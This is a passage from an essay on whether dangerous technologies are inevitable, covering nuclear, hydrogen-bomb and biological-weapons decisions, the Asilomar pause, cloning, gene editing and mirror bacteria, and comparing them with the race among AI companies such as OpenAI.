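The scientists who first pressed for work on an atomic bomb included Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in the United States and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain. All four were European émigrés of Jewish descent who dreaded what Hitler would do with such a weapon. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, dates the peak of this fear among American scientists to mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the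 Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as good as American ones and might have started sooner, which was a reasonable guess. The assumption also helped him argue for the faster American programme he already wanted.

The Americans moved from research to production at almost the same time as the Germans decided not to. The Germans thought a bomb would take an immense effort that they could hardly manage in wartime, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. From then on they ran a modest research programme on reactors.

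The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no serious progress. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, it could track the physicist Werner Heisenberg far too easily for someone working on a secret bomb, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. In February the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told congressmen that the country was probably in a race. By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. In November a scientific team following the Allied armies through Europe reported that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced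 until the Allies had seized the German laboratories and scientists the following spring.

Groves had a point, since nobody can prove that a secret project doesn't exist, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. But a country that races until it has no doubt left will keep racing for years without a rival. His rule also covers only the harm from losing and leaves out what might follow from winning, such as a new race with somebody else.

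The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when it rushed to build long-range missiles because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), officials sidelined army and navy doubts about this "missile gap" and kept the true state of the Soviet forces secret for years.

### Why Rotblat left and nearly everyone else stayed

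Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after learning late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting the enemy he thought the bomb was for.

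The head of security then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily showed that much of it was invented. He still had to promise not to tell anybody why he was leaving, and to say instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. Because his colleagues didn't know why he had left, they couldn't follow his example.

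Rotblat talked to other scientists before and after he left the project, and gathered why some who shared his doubts had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right, and wanted to wait until after the test to argue about using the bomb. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority, and that most had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what to do with it.

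This is one man's memory after forty years, and Wellerstein notes that a biographer has found other factors in Rotblat's departure. But none of the reasons Rotblat lists involves a rival's bomb. The project's motives seem to have changed over time. Until 1942 Germany was a real competitor, or close enough that a careful person would have treated it as one. For the next two years the competitor was mostly imaginary. By the end of 1944 the motives were curiosity, careers, sunk costs and a new purpose, the defeat of Japan. Wellerstein stresses the importance of this last change, which turned a weapon meant to deter a nuclear-armed Germany into one for striking first at a country that had no bomb.

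### The Franck Report

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory told the US government in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that it could not stay safe by keeping the bomb secret, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. They also argued that the United States could not monopolize the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and surely had some. A bigger stockpile would not help much either, they wrote, because a country that knew it was outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

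They wrote that without an effective international agreement, the race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. They estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, ten years after. The forecast was unusually accurate for one about technology, although Soviet spies helped speed up the work.

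The forecast was conditional, though. Franck and his colleagues believed that every country would dread nuclear war and want an agreement, so only a lack of trust stood in the way of one. In game theory terms, they thought they were in an assurance game. They wanted the United States to show the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island, because a country that had suddenly used it on a city would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They also wanted inspectors to ration uranium ore or account for every pound of it, since no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures. They advised the government to postpone even a demonstration if it thought control was hopeless, to delay the start of the race.

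The government did none of this. The Soviet bomb effort had been small before August 1945, according to the historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Stalin regarded the bombing of Japan as a move against him, and two weeks after Hiroshima he set up the committee that turned the Soviet effort into a crash programme. The United States had raced a rival that barely existed, and its success created a real one. A demonstration on an island probably would not have calmed Stalin, because it too would have shown him that the Americans had the bomb and he did not. Talks at the United Nations on international control began in 1946 and failed.

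Ord (2022) describes the bomb as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers in the war tried to build one. On Holloway's stricter count, only Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union decided during the war to build one. On either count, the later Soviet and British bombs support step 2 of the inevitability argument, that several parties can build the technology. The German case is hard to reconcile with step 3, that each party does best to build it whatever the others do. Germany's government was ruthless and at war, and it had many physicists, but it decided that the bomb was not worth the effort. Somebody did build the bomb, as step 4 predicts, but largely because the Americans wrongly believed that step 3 held for Germany.

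### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of light ones. Its makers can keep adding fuel, so its power has no natural limit. Physicists had discussed the idea since the war, when they called it the "Super". After the first Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence soon lobbied for it too.

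The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. On 30 October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present nevertheless opposed such an effort. They objected to this weapon in particular, not to nuclear weapons in general, since the same report recommended increasing the supply of bomb material and making atomic weapons for the battlefield.

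Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, said that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. The only reason to want such a large bomb was to devastate a vast area, so using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and it might become a weapon of genocide. They also thought that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

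This contradicts step 3, because the majority thought the United States would do better to hold back even if its rival did not. They also hoped to set an example that would limit "the totality of war", but this was the weaker part of their case. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and could not see why Stalin would follow an American example.

The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, objected more on principle. They wrote that no ethics that grants people individuality and dignity could justify using such a weapon, even against people in an enemy country. Because its power had no limit, they argued, its existence and the knowledge of how to make it endangered everyone. They called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the President say it was wrong to begin developing the weapon, and at the same time invite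 other nations to pledge not to build it either.

Fermi and Rabi thought such a pledge could work without inspectors. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and other countries could very probably detect the explosion, as the Americans had just detected the first Soviet atomic test. If someone cheated, the United States would still have its atomic stockpile. These conditions are close to ideal for an assurance game, in which each side needs to know only that the other has stopped.

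### "Can the Russians do it?"

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, made the opposite case in November. He argued that the Soviets were technically able to build the weapon, might have started years earlier, and, as a "government of atheists", were unlikely to refrain on moral grounds. If the United States gave the bomb up alone, the Soviet Union could easily end up as the only country that had it. He also argued that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise, and that a later American reversal might look like a threat of war. Strauss accepted that the weapon was horrible, but he thought all war was horrible, and he wanted American forces to be at least as well armed as anyone's until every country disarmed.

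Three of the five commissioners opposed the bomb. The military chiefs sided with Strauss and told President Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Truman found their paper persuasive. On 31 January 1950 he met with his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. By one account, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everyone nodded, he said, "we have no choice." In another account, published by Oxford University Press, he asked what the hell they were waiting for. That day he announced that he had directed the Commission "to continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He said in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) that this would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

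Truman did have a choice, and his scientific advisers had unanimously urged him not to develop the hydrogen bomb. To conclude that he had "no choice", he needed more than the fact that the Russians could build one (step 2). He also needed the claim that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would leave the United States helpless without one of its own, which the committee had denied.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote about Truman's decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman chose correctly between the options in front of him, but that those options were badly incomplete. Nobody presented Truman with Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which with a little more work would have become a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Bundy blames distrust of Stalin, the two camps' loathing of each other and secrecy, among other things. The secrecy was so tight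 that George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, did not know how many atomic bombs his own country had. Truman also hurried to decide before the newspapers could start a public debate, and the Soviet Union did not force any of this on him.

### Who tested what, and when

Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in March 1951. These are the main tests that followed, with their power in megatons, or millions of tons of TNT:

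| Date | Country | Test | Megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first full hydrogen bomb, a device of more than 50 tons | 10 |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large atomic bomb | 0.5 |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", powered partly by fusion | 0.4 |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a design that aircraft could carry | 15 |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first full Soviet hydrogen bomb | A few |

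In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York (1975) used these dates to ask what Truman would have risked by taking the committee's advice. He assumed the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. In his worst plausible case, they still test a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. But the Americans, alarmed by the Soviets' partly fusion-powered bomb of 1953, start a crash programme. With better computers than they had in 1950, they test their own between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months either way would hardly have mattered, because it takes years to turn a successful test into a stock of weapons.

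York thought it much more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958 without the Mike test. The test showed them that a far better design existed, and its fallout may have given them hints about it. If they had taken that long, the United States would have had the weapon first even after waiting three years.

Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, is broadly persuaded, and adds that the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons in 1955 to the Soviet Union's 200. He wonders, though, whether Teller and Ulam would have found their design without the crash programme, and nobody can say. Bundy accepts York's technical case but not its politics. A president who had renounced the bomb and then watched the Soviets test one would have suffered badly for it politically at home. That pressure is real, but it comes from voters and Congress, which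 makes it different from a race with a foreign rival.

### Whether the Soviets would have held back

Most of the evidence suggests that the Soviets would not have followed an American example of restraint. German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist, reports in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that the Soviet government ordered a study of the hydrogen bomb on 10 June 1948, more than nineteen months before Truman's announcement. Andrei Sakharov, who did much to design the Soviet bomb and later became a famous dissident, believed that his leaders would have seen any American renunciation as either a trick or stupidity. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he says they would have responded the same way in either case, by avoiding the trap and exploiting the stupidity. His own attitude at the time was much like Teller's. He recalls in the American Institute of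 Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* that he felt sure the work was indispensable to peace.

Sakharov was not one of Stalin's advisers, but he knew the programme from working on it. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation either, so Strauss was probably right on that point.

Other evidence in Goncharov's chronology is less helpful to Strauss. The order of June 1948 followed the arrival of documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for Moscow, which described American ideas for the Super in detail. Soviet leaders took them as direct evidence that the Americans might be making major advances, but the American work had a low priority and had produced nothing practical. The Soviets, like Compton in 1942, mistook a rival's interest in a weapon for a programme to build it.

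Sakharov's remark is also about the United States giving up the bomb alone. It is weaker evidence about a mutual ban, which each side could have checked by detecting the other's explosions, because no American official ever proposed one to Moscow. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have agreed. The last chance came in 1952, when Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime science for Roosevelt, privately urged Acheson to postpone the Mike test so that such a ban could be sought first, but Acheson refused. Stalin died four months after the test. York thought Stalin's successors might have been more willing to negotiate, though he put the chance of avoiding the weapon altogether at much less than even.

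By then Oppenheimer had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, he did so once the 1951 design showed that the bomb would work, largely because he thought the Soviets were bound to build one eventually.

The hydrogen bomb is therefore better evidence for the inevitability argument than the atomic bomb is. Two hostile countries could both build it, both did, and one of them would probably have gone ahead alone. This supports steps 2 and 4, but if York is right, steps 1 and 3 are weak, because a country with thousands of atomic bombs gained little by getting the larger weapon first and would have lost little by waiting. Asking whether to build it also mattered, contrary to step 5, because the answer could have changed the date by several years and perhaps meant negotiating with a different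 Soviet leader.

### Nine countries with the bomb, and many without

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Barnett and colleagues treat these weapons as their leading example of a technology that spread because it was too useful to refuse. In 1963, however, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and the number has never come close to that.

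Many countries that could have built a nuclear bomb did not. Canada worked on the Manhattan Project but never made its own bomb. Germany and Japan have had the skill and money for decades. Sweden studied a bomb for some twenty years, then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret programmes under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil, which had long suspected each other, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. South Africa did build six bombs, but later took them apart. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their soil back to Russia, although Moscow had kept control of launching them.

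Conscience doesn't explain all of this. Germany, Japan and South Korea can do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States protects them with its own. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons as the threats around it were receding. But protecting countries that hold back, penalizing those that don't, and letting rivals check on each other are ordinary ways for people to change the incentives in a race. If step 3 held for every capable country regardless of what the others did, none of these measures should have worked.

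Governments have also held back from using the bombs they have. In March 1953 President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that he and his Secretary of State agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed", as Holloway records. They did not destroy it, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

How reassuring this is about AI depends on which danger one fears. Each country that declines the bomb lowers the risk of nuclear war a little, so a world with nine nuclear powers is safer than one with 25. The number of countries that abstain matters much less if the danger is a superintelligence escaping control, because one builder is enough. The closest nuclear parallel is then the period before the first test, when a refusal would have had to include everyone able to build the weapon. Fermi and Rabi proposed such a refusal, but no president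 ever considered it.

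## Biological weapons, human cloning and mirror bacteria: technologies that were held back

On 25 November 1969, nearly twenty years after Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He limited American research to defensive work such as immunization, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks.

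### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since 1943. Nixon said publicly that their effects were unpredictable, might be impossible to control and could include worldwide epidemics. Many officials also doubted the weapons were very useful. The agents take days to cause illness, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

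*Biological warfare*, a book review by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology*, puts more weight on American planners' fear that hostile poor countries would copy the United States and acquire biological weapons, which are fairly cheap, as a "poor man's atomic bomb". By giving them up, Nixon could suggest that they weren't worth having. Tucker calls that message misleading, because secret American trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. He thinks the Vietnam War probably mattered too, since the United States was under heavy criticism for using toxic herbicides there. It is hard to know which reason counted most. Neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentions the decision in his memoirs, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

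None of these reasons depended on the Soviet Union giving up its biological weapons too. If such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, the United States was better off without them even if the Soviet Union kept them. Oppenheimer's committee had made much the same argument about the hydrogen bomb.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It came into force in 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union among its first members. The convention has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments later spent six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American secrets.

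The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Kissinger to give up biological weapons, at first found the Soviet story plausible.

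Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, providing stronger evidence than the satellites had. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

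The Soviets had cheated for nearly twenty years, and nobody has found that it gave them a decisive advantage. They couldn't use a secret weapon to frighten the United States into making concessions, and attacking with it would have risked nuclear retaliation. The United States held back alone and came to no known harm. So step 3 of the inevitability argument, that each party does best to build whatever the others do, seems to have been false for the Americans.

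The case is much less encouraging about persuading everyone to stop. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their programme. Sakharov thought Soviet leaders would have reacted the same way if Truman had renounced the hydrogen bomb. American restraint also gave no protection against a Soviet accident. The Sverdlovsk leak killed dozens of people rather than millions, partly because anthrax rarely spreads between people. A country that refused to build a superintelligence would be in a worse position, because it would suffer in any disaster its rival caused.

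### The pause on gene splicing

Scientists have sometimes stopped before any government told them to. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, for fear that the experiments would create a dangerous microbe. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a few experiments still off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year and relaxed them later, when the feared accidents did not happen.

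James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later turned against the restrictions. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh recalls Watson's complaint that colleagues were putting off research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". Watson said he would rather eat the engineered bacteria than be licked by a neighbour's dog.

Asilomar only delayed genetic engineering, though people often cite it as proof that scientists can refuse a technology. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. The researchers worked in a small field, depended on public grants and gave up only a few months of work. Asilomar is good evidence that such a group can pause when it is worried, but weak evidence that anyone can hold out for decades against a profitable product.

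### Cloned and gene-edited children

Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and in January 1998 nineteen European countries signed a ban. Britain made cloning people a crime in 2001. The US Congress debated a ban repeatedly but never passed one, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding.

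A company founded by a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby, but gave no evidence. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys, which suggests that cloning a person is feasible. Doing so would still involve many failed pregnancies and perhaps sick children, so a doctor would have good reason to refuse even if no law banned it.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to keep a father from passing it on. According to Zadeh, He Jiankui expected a Nobel Prize. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. China later made it a crime to implant an edited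 or cloned embryo. In 2019 eighteen scientists, including two pioneers of CRISPR, the editing tool he had used, called for a worldwide moratorium on making gene-edited children.

By 2020, at least 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of them allowed exceptions. The United States has a weaker barrier. Since late 2015, Congress has used its yearly budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start such a pregnancy, and that ban lapses unless Congress renews it.

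In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to develop embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first find out whether editing could be made safe. The same year, three scientific and industry groups that work on gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year moratorium. People who believe the technology is inevitable would expect this commercial pressure, but it came seven years after He Jiankui showed that embryo editing could be done.

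Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue cloning or heritable editing, even though they have no explicit agreement and the technology could make them more competitive. He Jiankui's case also shows the limits of this restraint. One scientist with a small team broke the rule, and the authorities could punish him only after the girls had been born.

### A warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts it 10 to 30 years away.

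Scientists warned about mirror organisms as early as 1992, but funders continued to treat them as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota and a member of the team, told Zimmer (2024) of the *New York Times* that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, grew worried as the work became more feasible and took his concerns to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on catastrophic risks. Adamala told Zadeh that nobody had ordered her to stop and that she had changed her mind very gradually.

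In December 2024 Adamala, Esvelt and 36 other scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Most had begun as sceptics, and some had once hoped to create such bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules and might not respond properly to reversed ones. The viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

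Adamala and colleagues did not trust safeguards. A laboratory could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this, and someone else could remove the safeguard on purpose. They also expected little benefit from creating the bacteria. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, because the body is slow to break them down, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. They therefore recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders say they won't pay for it. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

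The technical report behind the warning predicted that well-meant research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from JCVI, the research institute where several of the scientists work, describes the path as "not inevitable". The two statements are consistent because the warning, like the Franck Report, forecast what would happen unless people acted. The scientists published it to make people act.

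### What scientists and funders have done since

According to an article in Think Global Health, no scientist is known to still have the long-term goal of creating mirror life. Several American funders have ruled out paying for it, including Renaissance Philanthropy, which published its reasons in November 2025. The British foundation Wellcome covers mirror life in its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has only listed mirror biology among the subjects that people might misuse, Ireland reports.

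International bodies have mostly given advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief called for international guardrails well before anyone can make a mirror organism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. In February 2026 there was still no binding moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that he was disappointed because he thought a rule against research leading directly to mirror life was a simple thing to ask.

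Voluntary pauses can also fail without anyone noticing. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that when the National Institutes of Health lifted a three-year ban on some risky virus experiments in 2017, a batch of papers appeared at once, as if the work had continued during the ban. She wants funders and publishers to enforce the halt on mirror life, because scientists need money and somewhere to publish, though she said this would stop only legitimate work.

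The scientists disagree most about where to draw the line on research that could lead to mirror bacteria. According to Zadeh, the biologist Ting Zhu at Westlake University in China has been trying for ten years to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could speed up the search for new drugs, but John Glass, who leads synthetic biology at JCVI, warns that it would also bring mirror bacteria much closer. Sebastian Oehm, another of the scientists behind the warning, argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that regulators shouldn't "draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because anyone who stepped slightly over it would put the world at risk.

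Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told Zadeh that they would struggle to find food and would face fierce competition from natural bacteria. He also asks what else a ban might prevent, since nobody who worked on the first transistor could have foreseen the internet. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. Fady's centre is offering grants to test such questions without making anything close to a mirror bacterium.

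These doubts are reasonable, and the experiments may show that the warning was exaggerated. But if the benefits are as small as Adamala and colleagues believe, even a modest chance of such a disaster is enough reason to wait. Mirror life still didn't exist as of November 2026, according to *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026). British researchers had just proposed detecting it by how its molecules twist light, but had not yet tested the method.

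### Katja Grace's longer list

In the 2022 essay on slowing down AI, Grace argues that restraint is common, and lists technologies that people seem to have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), new recreational drugs, cloning, gene editing and several kinds of weapon. In another example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

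Grace adds that progress can be slow even when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing around 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Grace guesses that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people think.

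The examples on the list differ a great deal, and some of the technologies went ahead. Fracking expanded on an enormous scale in the United States, and doctors were treating patients with penicillin by the early 1940s. Grace also allows that weapons may be on the list only because they "just aren't useful". The list is therefore strong evidence that people often slow technologies down, but it contains few permanent refusals.

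AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a stricter test for what it calls resisted temptations. Someone must have had a strong incentive to pursue the technology but held back because of harms that would not soon fall on them, such as risks to distant people. This excludes refusals made purely out of self-interest. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) reports that the group had finished case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

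### Whether the advantages were too small to matter

The best objection to all these cases is that people gave up very little by holding back. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, make this objection when they say that restraint is easy if a technology has a good substitute or takes decades to bring benefits. The objection is stronger for some cases than for others.

The availability of substitutes only partly explains why countries gave up biological weapons. The United States gave them up when it had nuclear weapons to rely on, but the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and built a vast biological programme anyway. Biological weapons weren't weak either, if Tucker is right about the secret trials. Countries without nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute, yet most of them joined the treaty and, as far as anyone knows, kept to it.

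The reply is more convincing for cloning and gene editing, because a government that refuses these technologies gives up little, at least for now. The benefits of cloning would come slowly, and nobody knows how to edit an embryo so that it grows into a more productive worker. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead.

Mirror bacteria are the weakest of the three examples of restraint because giving them up sacrifices little, as the people who want to stop them agree. Oehm says in BBC Science Focus that mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful, unlike mirror molecules, which are very useful and not very dangerous. This makes the halt easy to defend, but it proves little about whether people would hold back a technology with large rewards.

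The reply fits geoengineering less well. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a government that acted alone would see much of that benefit go to other countries, and it would be blamed for any drought that followed. Similarly, the regulators who blocked trials of the strep A vaccine would have earned nothing from a successful vaccine but would have had to answer for a harmful one.

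In several of these cases, then, the people who could refuse the technology had little to gain from it. The owners and staff of AI companies, by contrast, stand to make a great deal of money. AI also brings benefits quickly and may have no good substitute, so the reply is largely right that these cases can't show that people will refuse AI.

Grace argues that no economic force pushes anyone to build an AI that would probably destroy its maker, because such a machine has no value to the maker. Someone might still build it by mistake. If Grace is right, how tempting a technology is depends on what its builders believe. Adamala stopped being tempted to build a mirror cell when she changed her mind about the danger, even though the science that made it possible kept improving.

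### Which conditions helped, and which hold for AI

Four conditions seem to make restraint easier, though none of the three cases had all of them.

| | Biological weapons | Cloned or edited children | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few could build it | No | No | Yes, for now | Yes, for now |
| Others can see the work | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| The builders share the fear | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
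| People acted early | No | Yes | Yes | Too late for AI in general, not for superintelligence |

AI most resembles the technologies that were held back in having few builders, since only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems. That may change if training gets cheaper.

Large AI data centres are also hard to hide, but the Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning against relying on this. Satellite photographs showed the plants but not whether the people inside were making vaccines or weapons. An inspector outside a data centre has a similar difficulty, because the same chips can serve customers or train a more dangerous model.

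Shared fear is the condition AI most clearly lacks. The scientists who wanted to build mirror bacteria came to agree that nobody should, and could move to related work they considered safe. AI developers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and many who take the danger seriously believe they should build it themselves. Lentzos's remedy is also weaker for AI, because AI companies get their money from investors and customers and don't need a journal to publish their results.

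The mirror-life scientists also acted at least ten years before anyone could build mirror bacteria, when no company was selling them and no government was relying on them. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet either, but developers approach it by improving products that people already pay for. Mirror bacteria are distinct from mirror drugs, so a regulator can ban the bacteria and allow the drugs. The same improvement to an AI system can make it both more useful and more dangerous, and a limit set as early as Oehm recommends would forbid something that companies already want to sell.

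## AI companies, the race and the proposals to slow down

Before they started building AI, several of the people who run the leading AI companies said it might be catastrophic. They gave much the same reason for going ahead, saying that somebody would build it anyway and that they would be more careful.

### Founding a company because someone else will build it

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Musk has often said that he wanted a counterweight because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take the dangers seriously. Altman, Musk and others announced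 OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Altman went straight from the forecast to the decision without asking whether Google racing a new rival might be more dangerous than Google working alone. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that came close to AGI first, for example one with a better than even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI decides which rivals are careful enough, and it has never invoked the promise.

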